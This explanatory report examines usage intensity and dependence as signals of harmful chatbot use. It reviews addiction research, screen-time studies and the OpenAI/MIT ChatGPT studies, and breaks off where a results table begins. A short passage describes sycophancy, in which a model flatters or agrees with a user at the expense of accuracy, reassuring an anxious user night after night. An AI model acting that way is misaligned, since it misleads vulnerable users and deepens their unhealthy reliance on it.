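# Usage intensity and dependence on the model as signals of harmful chatbot use

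## What do usage intensity and dependence each measure?

Usage intensity and dependence on the model are two signals that chatbot use may be harming someone. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies, and people use them for work, study, advice and company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. Some AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, have tens of millions of users. Most of these people are presumably fine, but companies, regulators and researchers want to identify those who aren't.

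A programmer might spend six hours a day with a chatbot. She has it write functions, runs the tests, reads its changes and discards many of them. A student might spend fifteen minutes a night asking a chatbot whether he is a good person. His sister and friends have told him he is, but he trusts only the chatbot's answer, and he asks again the next night.

Usage intensity is how much a person uses a chatbot, counted in minutes, messages, sessions or days of use. The programmer uses the model for 24 times as many minutes as the student. A person depends on the model when it is their main or only source of validation, belief or decisions, so that losing it or being contradicted by it would unsettle them. Validation means outside confirmation that one's feelings, views or worth are sound. Only the student depends on the model in this sense. The programmer would lose an afternoon and be annoyed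 if the model went down, but she could still judge whether a function works.

She may be getting worse at writing code on her own, which is a different kind of loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, compares such losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. The person loses the skill but can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

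Since a person can be high on one measure and low on the other, users fall into four groups.

| Intensity | Dependence | Example | Would a limit on hours catch them? | Would a test for dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The programmer, who checks the chatbot's work | Yes | No |
| Low | High | The student, who trusts no other answer about his worth | No | Yes |
| High | High | Someone who talks to a companion for hours a day and grieves when an update changes it | Yes | Yes |
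| Low | Low | Someone who asks for a recipe twice a week | No | No |

The choice of signal matters only for people whose usage and dependence don't match, like the programmer and the student. If such people were rare, a company could just count hours of use. *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, a survey of 800 people, gives some reason to expect mismatches. Overall dependence rose with frequency of use, but emotional and cognitive dependence were highest among those who used AI three or four times a week, rather than among the most frequent users.

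"High" and "low" are simplifications. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) sorted users into five bands of daily use, from under 30 minutes to over four hours. The programmer would fall in the top band and the student in the bottom one, but nothing in particular changes for users at four hours. Dependence scores have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) translated a questionnaire called the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale into Spanish. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so anyone who wants to separate high scores from low ones has to choose a threshold.

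### Counting use

A provider can measure intensity with little extra work because its servers already record when each message arrives. From those times an analyst can work out minutes, messages, sessions, days of use, the time of day and the length of any one conversation. These measures can rank the same people differently. A programmer who gives a coding agent one long job may send three messages in an hour, while somebody making small talk sends sixty. The student is a light user by minutes, but he uses the chatbot late at night on thirty days out of thirty, so a company that counted days would rank him near the top.

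Choosing a unit for measuring usage involves guessing what the harm is. Time of day matters if the worry is lost sleep. The length of a single conversation matters partly because of how the system behaves. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one area where the company is working to strengthen its safeguards.

Some measures compare users with each other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, defined "power users" as people who on some day ranked among the top 1,000 senders of messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. This is a sensible way to find heavy users to study, but it would be an odd way to detect harm, because the top 1,000 always contains 1,000 people, whether or not any of them is in trouble. A provider's logs also cover only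 its own product, so if someone splits three hours evenly across three apps, each company sees only one hour of use.

### Finding dependence

Dependence is harder to measure than usage intensity because it concerns what else a person has to rely on. Researchers can ask people about it, look for it in their messages to the chatbot, or observe what happens when the chatbot changes or becomes unavailable.

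Studies that ask users about dependence usually use a questionnaire. One item in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reads "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes an item on whether losing the AI would feel like losing an important person. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items with seven possible answers each. They cover trusting the chatbot's replies too much, consulting it compulsively and having difficulty functioning without access to it.

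Many questionnaire items about dependence concern emotional dependence, which involves comfort, approval and attachment, including distress when the model is unavailable. A person can also depend on a chatbot for beliefs or decisions without being fond of it, for example by asking it whether to leave a job and relying only on its answer. A questionnaire can detect either kind of dependence only if people notice it in themselves and admit it.

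Analysing what people write doesn't require such candour, but it does require a classifier, an automated test that labels whether a conversation shows a given feature. The classifier here is usually a language model with written instructions. In a simple example from Phang and colleagues, it reads a snippet of chat and answers yes, no or unsure to whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey".

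The classifiers in *Who's in Charge?* make more ambitious judgments, on a scale from none to severe. They mainly rate disempowerment potential, the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The instructions include examples similar to both imagined users. "Tell me if I'm a good person" is an example of using the AI as an arbiter of right and wrong, and a user who asks that forty times in one conversation gets the top rating. Using the AI extensively for coding does not count as dependency. Sharma and colleagues instruct the classifier not to confuse heavy use with dependence and to consider what happens when the AI is unavailable.

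The classifiers also split the definition above across several scales. Seeking a moral verdict falls under value judgments, self-worth that depends on the replies falls under attachment, and being unable to cope without access falls under reliance. The student could score on the first two scales and still get "none" for reliance. The classifiers also rate one conversation at a time, so a month of short nightly chats might look like thirty mild cases.

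The most direct evidence of dependence is how a user reacts when the chatbot disappears or changes. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion more distant, the user felt something like grief, despite knowing that it wasn't human. Smaller disruptions can also cause distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a man who told his companion that his wife was cheating on him and was distressed when it responded by asking for his name.

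Outages are hard to use as evidence, though, because the provider has no conversation to record while one lasts. It learns about a user's distress only if the user returns and writes about it, or complains somewhere else.

### Neighbouring terms

Affective use means turning to a chatbot for emotional reasons such as support, relationship advice or companionship. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 22-year-old woman describes asking ChatGPT whether her feelings were invalid and whether she was overreacting. She was looking for validation, but that alone doesn't make her dependent, because she may also have asked other people, such as her mother.

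Problematic use is hard for a person to regulate and interferes with the rest of their life. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) traces the idea to research on behavioural addiction, where the usual signs include preoccupation, loss of control over time spent, needing more of the activity for the same satisfaction, and distress when it is unavailable. Someone could lose every evening to role-play with a chatbot without caring about its opinion of them, which would be problematic use without much dependence. But the two overlap. When Suh and colleagues adapted a problematic-use questionnaire, they dropped the item on feeling anxious without access because it was too similar to a dependence item in the same survey.

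Functional impairment is damage to sleep, work, study, health or relationships caused by a pattern of behaviour. People disagree about whether chatbot use often leads to it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that chatbot addiction has no agreed definition and that critics of the idea see too little evidence of impairment.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for the student because a sycophantic model will give him the answer he wants every night. Zaboski, Sugino and King point out in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) that a relative answers "Am I a bad person?" once or twice and then stops, whereas a user can regenerate a chatbot's reply until it fits the doubt exactly.

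Any of these measures can be inaccurate if people conceal the extent or nature of their use from family, clinicians, employers, researchers or the provider. Concealment is also a symptom on the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues adapted.

### Signal, cause and harm

People often confuse signals of harm, causes of harm and the harm itself, which each need separate evidence. A signal is more common among people who are being harmed than among everyone else. A cause produces the harm, so removing it would leave people better off. The harm itself is damage such as lost sleep, a failed exam or a lapsed friendship.

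Hours of use can signal harm without causing it. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, and loneliness does the damage, hours would be a decent signal but cutting them would achieve nothing. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, and find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. Hours can also cause harm, though, if they replace sleep. A company deciding whom to offer help can use a signal that doesn't cause harm, but a limit will only reduce harm if it applies to a cause.

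*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, suggests that emotional dependence may magnify the consequences of an unsafe reply, because advice from a trusted confidant can carry more weight than the same words from an impersonal tool. If so, a dependent user might come to no harm for months and then be harmed when the model gives a bad answer.

People also disagree about whether dependence is itself a harm. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance and attachment as conditions that may make harm more likely. They note that patients treat doctors as authorities, which is usually appropriate. But a parent might think something has gone badly wrong with the student, who sleeps well and passes his exams but cannot take his sister's word about his own character. This disagreement affects how accurate a test for dependence appears. If a test flags the student, someone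 who counts only functional impairment as harm will consider it a false alarm, while the parent will consider it correct.

### Who wants a signal, and for what

Product teams at AI companies need a test that can run automatically over millions of accounts. OpenAI already acts on both signals. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), ChatGPT responds to intensity by suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also responds to dependence by training its models to encourage real-world connection when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, which would be roughly a million people if 700 million use ChatGPT each week. Any automatic test trades precision (the share of flagged people who have the problem) against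 recall (the share of people with the problem whom it flags).

Regulators need a measure that outsiders can check, and Bengio and colleagues list limited access to data on how people use AI among the main obstacles for policymakers. A rule based on minutes of use is easy to write and fairly easy to audit. To write one based on dependence, regulators would first have to decide which questionnaire or classifier to use.

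Clinicians can ask patients directly about their chatbot use. Zaboski and colleagues propose recording how long a patient uses AI but leaving it out of the severity score, and rating impairment separately, because heavy users may not be impaired. Their concern is exposure therapy, in which patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder learn to tolerate uncertainty. A patient who privately asks a chatbot for reassurance can undo that work in a few minutes.

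Parents can often see how long their children spend talking to a chatbot, but not what they talk about. Many have reason to be curious. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of US teenagers have tried AI companions and 52% use them regularly.

The advantages of measuring intensity are mostly practical. It is easy to measure and objective, since two analysts with the same log and the same definition will get the same number, and nobody has to read private chats. Dependence is much closer to what people fear. Parents who worry about a son like the student are worried about his reliance on the chatbot, not the fifteen minutes he spends on it. But to detect that reliance, a company would have to run a classifier over his chats or persuade him to fill in a questionnaire.

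## What did research on games, phones and the internet learn about counting hours?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had to choose between counting hours and looking for more direct signs of harm. When people began to worry about internet and computer game addiction in the 1990s, the most visible sign was how much time the supposed addicts spent at a screen. Researchers have since stopped treating hours as a criterion for a disorder, though most would still treat them as a clue.

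### Addiction to an activity

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a substance. Researchers look for preoccupation, loss of control, withdrawal (distress without the activity) and tolerance (needing more of it for the same effect). They also look at whether the activity displaces other parts of life and whether the person uses it to regulate their mood. The psychologist Mark Griffiths put a version of this list into a "components model", which many later questionnaires follow.

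The list does not include hours of use. The closest item is tolerance, but it concerns a growing need, which one person could have at one hour a day and another could lack at six.

The World Health Organization took the same approach when it added gaming disorder to ICD-11, its current International Classification of Diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people with the disorder have impaired control over gaming, give it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or escalate despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair their family life, social life, education, work or similar areas, normally for at least 12 months. The definition sets no threshold for hours, and the World Economic Forum's *'Gaming disorder' has been classified as a mental health condition* (2018) explains that it doesn't imply that any specific amount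 of gaming leads to a disorder. WHO does advise players to be alert to how much time they spend, particularly when gaming crowds out everything else, so a large number of hours is a reason to ask further questions.

No such diagnosis exists for chatbots. A similar one, based on functional impairment rather than hours, wouldn't apply to the programmer or the student from the previous section, since neither is impaired. It would avoid the false alarm about the programmer but miss the student's dependence.

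### Keen players and addicted players

The best-known evidence against counting hours came out of research on why some students did well on computing courses. John Charlton was investigating that question in 1993 as a doctoral student at what is now the University of Bolton. According to the university's *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions*, he helped develop a scale that ran from apathy about computers to strong engagement with them, and the engaged students got better results. When the debate about computer addiction grew a few years later, Charlton suspected that researchers were borrowing criteria from pathological gambling and mistaking this sort of enthusiasm for illness.

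In *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, Charlton and Danforth (2007) tested that distinction on 442 players of Asheron's Call, an online role-playing game. They used factor analysis, which finds questionnaire items that tend to go together. The standard criteria for addiction split into two clusters. The "core" criteria went with addiction, while the "peripheral" criteria went with high engagement, which they considered harmless. The examples in the table apply their criteria to chatbots.

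| Criterion | Cluster | What it might look like with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Core | Arguments at home, or missed deadlines, because of the chats |
| Withdrawal | Core | Agitation when the service is down |
| Relapse and reinstatement | Core | Deleting the app and reinstalling it a week later |
| Behavioural salience | Core | The need to chat dominates the person's life |
| Cognitive salience | Peripheral | Thinking about the next session while doing the dishes |
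| Tolerance | Peripheral | Spending more time on it each month |
| Euphoria | Peripheral | A buzz of excitement when it does something clever |

The programmer probably meets all three peripheral criteria. So does anyone who has recently taken up chess.

If the two clusters are distinct, they should also relate differently to personality. Charlton and Danforth tested this in *Validating the distinction between computer addiction and engagement* (2010), a later survey of 388 Asheron's Call players. Traits such as low emotional stability and low agreeableness predicted about 20% of the variation in addiction scores, but only about 2% of that in engagement scores.

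Deleuze, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Passion or addiction?*, then gave a French version of the questionnaire to 268 students at a Belgian university who played online games at least weekly, and asked how many hours they played. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Weekly hours had a correlation of 0.26 with engagement and 0.20 with addiction, a difference well within chance. Symptoms of depression had a correlation of 0.27 with addiction and a negligible 0.06 with engagement. A company that picked out the heaviest players in this group would have found enthusiasts about as readily as people in trouble. The sample was a small group of volunteers who estimated their own hours, but the result is what you'd expect if people play a lot for more than one reason.

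Deleuze and colleagues also objected to the proposed criteria for Internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which lists the disorder as a condition for further study. A diagnosis requires any five of nine criteria, which are a mix of core and peripheral ones. Someone who thinks about a game all day, wants to play more each month, plays to cheer themselves up, gets irritable when the server is down and lies to their flatmates about how late they stayed up could meet five criteria without any damage to their work or friendships. ICD-11, by contrast, requires impairment for a diagnosis.

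In the 2007 study, however, players who met the core criteria played significantly more hours a week than those who met only the peripheral ones, so hours did help somewhat to distinguish the two groups. The pattern of answers also suggested that players meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones. If so, enthusiasm is sometimes a stage on the way to addiction, and heavy use could be an early warning. But a survey taken at one moment can't show how many enthusiasts later become addicted.

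The clusters are also hard to tell apart. Seah and Cairns (2008) found that the distinction was even less clear for video games than for computing in general, and that players who felt more immersed scored much higher on a combined scale of addiction and engagement (a correlation of 0.76). Part of the difficulty is that items measuring the two can be very similar. In the version that Deleuze and colleagues used, agreeing that you often feel agitated when you aren't playing counts towards addiction, while agreeing that you would hate to go without the game for more than a few days counts towards healthy engagement. Chatbot studies face the same problem, because distress at losing the model is part of what dependence means, but the same answer could come from someone who is attached to it or someone who just likes it a lot.

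### Kardefelt-Winther's warning

Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and other addiction researchers argued in 2017 that their field had begun to treat common behaviour as illness. They proposed that a behavioural addiction must involve significant and persistent functional impairment. They would exclude a hobby or passion that someone pursues persistently but keeps under control, and behaviour that is better described as a way of coping.

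The exclusions drew most of the criticism. Griffiths replied in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017) that if psychiatrists applied the same exclusions to drug users, they would diagnose few as addicts. This is a good point, particularly about coping, because many people drink to cope with grief and some of them are alcoholics.

The group conceded part of this in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues, 2017), which narrowed the exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stressors or losses. Under the revised rule, someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a month after a bereavement has no disorder, but they might have one if the habit continues for years and severely disrupts their life.

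Griffiths held that research had demonstrated both tolerance and withdrawal in gamers. Billieux and colleagues answered that this may be true if "tolerance" just means wanting to do something more and "withdrawal" means being reluctant to give it up. But they doubted that the words were useful in that sense. On their view, wanting to play the piano more than last year is not a symptom, even though it fits that definition of tolerance.

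A 2026 review, *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, repeats their main point that the frequency or amount of an activity isn't enough to establish an addiction, and gives heavy smartphone use and binge-watching as cases researchers still debate. Another 2026 review, *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, adds that the field lacks rigorous data following people over time. It cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. A provider that flagged people after one month of heavy use would presumably include many whose heavy use would soon pass.

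### How well do people know their own hours?

Another problem is that much of the research on screen time relies on people's own reports of how much they use their devices. Phones can now record this directly, so researchers can check the reports.

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that had both self-reports and logs of the same people's use. Across 44 studies and about 52,000 participants, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. If both measures follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the people in the top tenth by reported use would also be in the top tenth by logged use.

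Group averages were unreliable too. In 49 comparisons collected by Parry and colleagues, a group's average estimate was within 5% of its average logged use in only three. Of the remaining 46 groups, half overestimated and half underestimated. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* found an overestimate among 319 people, who reported an average of 146 minutes a day on four social media platforms while their phones recorded 102. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025) found an underestimate among 495 adolescents, who as a group reported 1.44 hours of social media a day over the past year while their phones recorded 1.64.

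If these errors were random, they would mostly make real relationships look weaker. But Parry and colleagues point to studies in which the size of the error depended on how much people used their devices, and to one in which it depended on their well-being. Errors of this kind are worse because they can produce a relationship that isn't there. For example, an unhappy person who feels they waste time on their phone may report more hours than a happy person who uses theirs just as much.

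There are some signs of this in the study of 495 adolescents. Their scores for social media addiction were more strongly associated with the hours they reported than with the hours their phones recorded (standardised coefficients of 0.15 and 0.06, where 0 means no association). Internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, were associated with reported hours over the past year but not with recorded hours. All these associations were weak.

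Scores on problematic-use questionnaires match actual use even less closely than people's estimates of their time do. Across 19 studies, Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between these scores and logged use, which they take as a reason for caution when researchers use such scales to make claims about usage. But if a good scale measures loss of control and interference with life, and those are different from time, its correlation with time should be low. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether a questionnaire is bad or is a good measure of something other than time.

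The problem with self-reports affects the surveys that outside researchers rely on, including those that group users by how many hours a day they say they spend on chatbots. Chatbot companies can avoid it because they have logs.

### Screen time and well-being

The best-known estimate of how screen time relates to well-being comes from Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski at the University of Oxford, who analysed surveys of over 300,000 teenagers and parents in the US and UK. They were concerned that earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An analyst has to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use and what else to control for, and Orben and Przybylski counted over 600 million possible combinations of these choices. They ran a large sample of the combinations and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve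 analysis.

*Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019), from the Oxford Internet Institute, found a negative but tiny association between technology use and well-being. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. A teenager whose screen time is one standard deviation above average, which is more than roughly five in six of their peers, would have a predicted well-being 0.06 standard deviations below average. Nobody would notice that difference in a person they knew. In the same data, regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. The association for being bullied was 4.3 times as large as for technology use, and getting enough sleep was also much more strongly associated with well-being than screen time was.

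These surveys used self-reported hours, but more accurate measurement hasn't shown a stronger relationship. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* notes that studies linking heavier screen time to lower well-being have typically relied on self-reports, while studies using logs more often find low or non-existent correlations.

Orben and Przybylski's result is compatible with serious harm to a small group of heavy users. Suppose a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and screens lower the well-being of one in twenty of those heavy users by two standard deviations, which is a severe drop. The average for heavy users would fall by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and knowing who was a heavy user would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. But in this example hours would also be a very poor way to find the harmed teenagers, because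 nineteen out of twenty heavy users would be unharmed.

### The case for still watching hours

The simplest argument for paying attention to hours is that a day has a fixed length, so time spent on a screen takes time from other activities. The argument is stronger when use is extreme. Some of the evidence comes from one of Charlton's own surveys of online gamers, reported in GamesIndustry.biz's *Virtually addicted*. The gamers played 18.5 hours a week on average. Half said they weren't getting enough sleep, 35% missed meals to keep playing, 40% said gaming caused arguments at home and 30% said it interfered with their work.

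Those figures are high for a group that Charlton thought other researchers were too quick to call addicted. But most people with an absorbing hobby could say yes to some of the questions in the published questionnaire, such as whether gaming has "sometimes" interfered with work. The survey also had no comparison group of people who played less.

The psychologist Jean Twenge makes a similar argument about social media. She told WNYC in *The truth about teens, social media and the mental health crisis* that 22% of 10th-grade girls in the US spend seven or more hours a day on it. Between 2010 and 2021, the share of 10th and 12th graders who slept seven hours or less a night rose from a third to nearly a half. The two trends coinciding doesn't establish that one caused the other, but it's hard to see how someone could fit seven hours of social media around school without losing something. At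 that level, a count of hours may be a reasonable proxy for lost sleep. The programmer's six hours are different because they are her job and don't displace it, but you couldn't tell that from a log of minutes.

Another objection is that studies comparing individuals can miss harm to a whole group. Jonathan Haidt argues on his site After Babel that social media changed the social life of an entire generation, including teenagers who don't use it. A girl who quits Instagram alone might be worse off, even if all girls would be better off quitting together. Comparing heavy users with light users would then underestimate the damage, because the light users have been harmed too. If Haidt is right, the hours a person spends are a poor guide to whether they are being harmed.

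Researchers also disagree about whether heavy use comes before mental health problems or after them. *Associations of time spent on different types of digital media*, a 2025 study of Swedish adolescents, cites growing evidence that high use may precede and cause mental health problems. It also cites earlier work suggesting that each influences the other, and its own data can't settle the question because it surveyed participants only once. If heavy use does come first, limiting it could help, even though hours are a weak signal of who is in trouble. A later section covers the evidence on gaming curfews and other limits.

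### Taking the questionnaires to chatbots

Researchers who wanted to measure unhealthy chatbot use mostly started from existing questionnaires. The 2025 ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used two from different traditions. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, measures the problem as excessive use and includes an item on hiding that use from others. A high score suggests that someone has trouble stopping. The ADS-9, a short affective dependence scale that Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published in 2022, came from research on people who depend emotionally on other people, so a high score suggests trouble being without a particular partner.

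Most chatbot scales follow the first tradition. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one earlier scale adapted from a six-item social media addiction scale, with one item for each of Griffiths's components, and another adapted from a measure of compulsive smartphone use. They thought these scales missed things specific to AI, such as letting it think for you, and tried to cover them in their own.

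The researchers first asked 64 Chinese college students how dependent they felt on conversational AI, then interviewed the 31 who rated themselves most dependent. They used the interviews and existing scales for gaming, smartphones, social media and short videos to write 51 items covering eight themes. Six of the themes, including tolerance, withdrawal and relapse, came largely from the addiction literature. The other two, "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing", are much closer to what this report means by dependence.

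Chen and colleagues then gave the items to several hundred students and used factor analysis to drop those that didn't fit a clear pattern. Twenty items survived, in four groups:

- **Uncontrollability:** frequent use, needing more of it and struggling to control it.
- **Withdrawal symptoms:** unpleasant feelings when a network fault, a time limit or a server crash gets in the way.
- **Mood modification:** using the AI to feel better.
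- **Negative impact:** conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining social competence.

Neither the intimacy items nor the cognitive outsourcing items remained a separate group. Both may still be important or common, because factor analysis finds which answers vary together, and most of the items came from addiction research. The student who trusts only the chatbot's verdict on his character could score low on the resulting scale, because he has no trouble keeping to fifteen minutes a night and has noticed no negative impact.

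Chen and colleagues checked the scale against other questionnaires completed by 687 students. Scores rose with social media addiction, loneliness and insecure attachment, and also with the frequency and duration of AI use. The link with social media addiction is weak evidence, because they had drawn on the same social media scale when writing their own items. In a further survey, higher scores predicted worse psychological outcomes and lower well-being. Of the four groups, withdrawal symptoms and negative impact were more closely linked to poor outcomes than uncontrollability and mood modification were.

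That is roughly the pattern Charlton and Danforth would have predicted. Withdrawal and conflict are core criteria for addiction, while frequent use and tolerance are things keen users report. The students all described themselves, and a gloomy person might answer every question gloomily. Still, the pattern suggests that anyone who adapts an addiction scale to chatbots should look at its parts separately, because enthusiasm alone can raise the total score.

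### Is it an addiction?

Critics such as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues (2025) think researchers should not talk about AI addiction. Their objection resembles Kardefelt-Winther's. They say the existing studies don't provide enough evidence that people suffer negative consequences or functional impairment. If you rewrite a social media questionnaire to mention ChatGPT, some people will score high by agreeing that they think about ChatGPT a lot and use it more than they used to, and many of them will be like the programmer.

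For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries in which users described their addictive use of chatbots. Some entries seem to describe more than enthusiasm. One user keeps deleting and reinstalling the app, finds nothing else exciting, and reports that doing anything else makes their chest hurt. Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior researcher, said in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that AI addiction causes many harms, "yet some researchers deny it's even a real issue".

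The posts are decent evidence that some people experience chatbot use this way. They can't show how many do, because Shen's team searched for discussions of addiction and kept only those by people who described having the problem. The symptom counts also give the critics some support. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common was salience, which appeared in 55% of those 197. But salience was defined as an activity dominating a person's thoughts or behaviour, and Charlton and Danforth had found that thinking about something a lot belongs with healthy engagement. Conflict with other tasks, the symptom closest to impairment, appeared in 63 of the 197 entries, or 32%. About 23% described relapse and 19% withdrawal.

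So the two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Sixty-three accounts of disrupted lives are enough to show that some people are impaired, but they don't support diagnosing everyone who scores highly on a questionnaire, which is the critics' main worry.

Shen's team also found that "addiction" covered quite different situations. The largest group, with 125 entries, involved people absorbed in role-play and fictional worlds. Another 86 involved emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, including a user with low self-esteem who was hooked on its constant compliments and the feeling of validation. Thirteen involved people stuck in endless rounds of questions and answers. The role-players' problem is mainly where their time and attention go, which gaming researchers would recognise. Gaming research has much less to offer on the user who had come to need the chatbot's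 approval, because people don't usually look to games for that.

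## Do people who spend more time with a chatbot fare worse?

The most detailed evidence on usage intensity comes from two companion studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. Unlike most researchers who study screen time, the teams had the company's own logs. One study examined people's existing use of ChatGPT. For the other, researchers paid about a thousand people to use it every day for a month. In both, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence on average. But neither study shows that the extra time caused the dependence, and experiments that changed how people used chatbots have given mixed results.

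### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

In the first study, Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to the model, because they expected speech to encourage affective use. They compared power users, drawn from each day's top senders of voice messages, with a random sample of voice users.

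Phang and colleagues acknowledge that picking people by message volume presupposes a strong correlation between using ChatGPT a lot and using it emotionally. Whether that correlation exists is part of what we'd like to find out. The comparison can show whether heavy users differ from typical ones, but it is a poor way to find dependent people who use ChatGPT lightly. Someone like the student could have entered this study only through the random sample.

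The researchers' classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, work in two stages. Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and potential dependence on the model for emotional support. Twenty narrower classifiers then check for particular behaviour, each running only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. Twelve of them cover the user's messages (seeking support, for example), six cover the assistant's (using a pet name, for example) and two cover exchanges between them.

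Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe. All five broad classifiers should return "no", and the analysis stops there. If he adds that he has been cooking for one since the divorce and the evenings are very long, the loneliness classifier will probably return "yes", and the system then checks for things like seeking support. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but if the broad classifiers wrongly pass over a conversation, the system doesn't analyze it further. Phang and colleagues had only checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, and they treat the output as descriptive statistics, not as reliable judgments about single conversations.

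Power users triggered all the classifiers for affective use more often than the random sample did, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. But the researchers also ranked the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English by how often they triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered it rarely, for example in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. A company that flagged all 6,000 would have flagged many people who talk to ChatGPT a lot but show little sign of affective use.

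A survey by Phang and colleagues found even smaller differences. It received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from power users and the rest from a random sample of users. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend or preferred it to people. The random sample reported slightly more casual conversation with ChatGPT than the power users did. Respondents may not have been typical, because the survey was an optional pop-up on the website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

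About 400 people both answered the survey and spoke mostly English, so the researchers could compare their answers with their conversations. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

The researchers also followed the power users for three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a line to the share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had rising lines. Some decline would be expected, because people entered the group on an unusually busy day and might have returned to their normal use anyway. The results give no sign that heavy voice use generally leads to increasingly emotional use. For the users whose lines rose,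 the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had drawn them in or something had happened in their lives.

### A month of daily use

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in return for $100.

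The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of task, making nine conditions in all. One version was text-only. The other two let participants talk to a voice, which the researchers had instructed to be emotionally engaging in one version and more distant and professional in the other. Some participants discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others discussed a set impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

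Participants used the study account for 5.32 minutes a day on average, with the lightest user averaging about one minute and the heaviest 27.65. "Heavy use" in this trial was therefore quite modest. The student's fifteen minutes a night would have put him among the heaviest users, while the programmer's six hours a day is 13 times the trial's maximum, so the trial provides little evidence about people like her. It also measured only the time spent on that account, and about a third of participants had already been using other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more than a few times a week.

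Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes with questionnaires. The last column of the table gives the coefficient for daily time from the first version of their paper. This is the predicted difference in final score, for each extra unit of daily time, between people in the same condition with the same age, gender and starting score.

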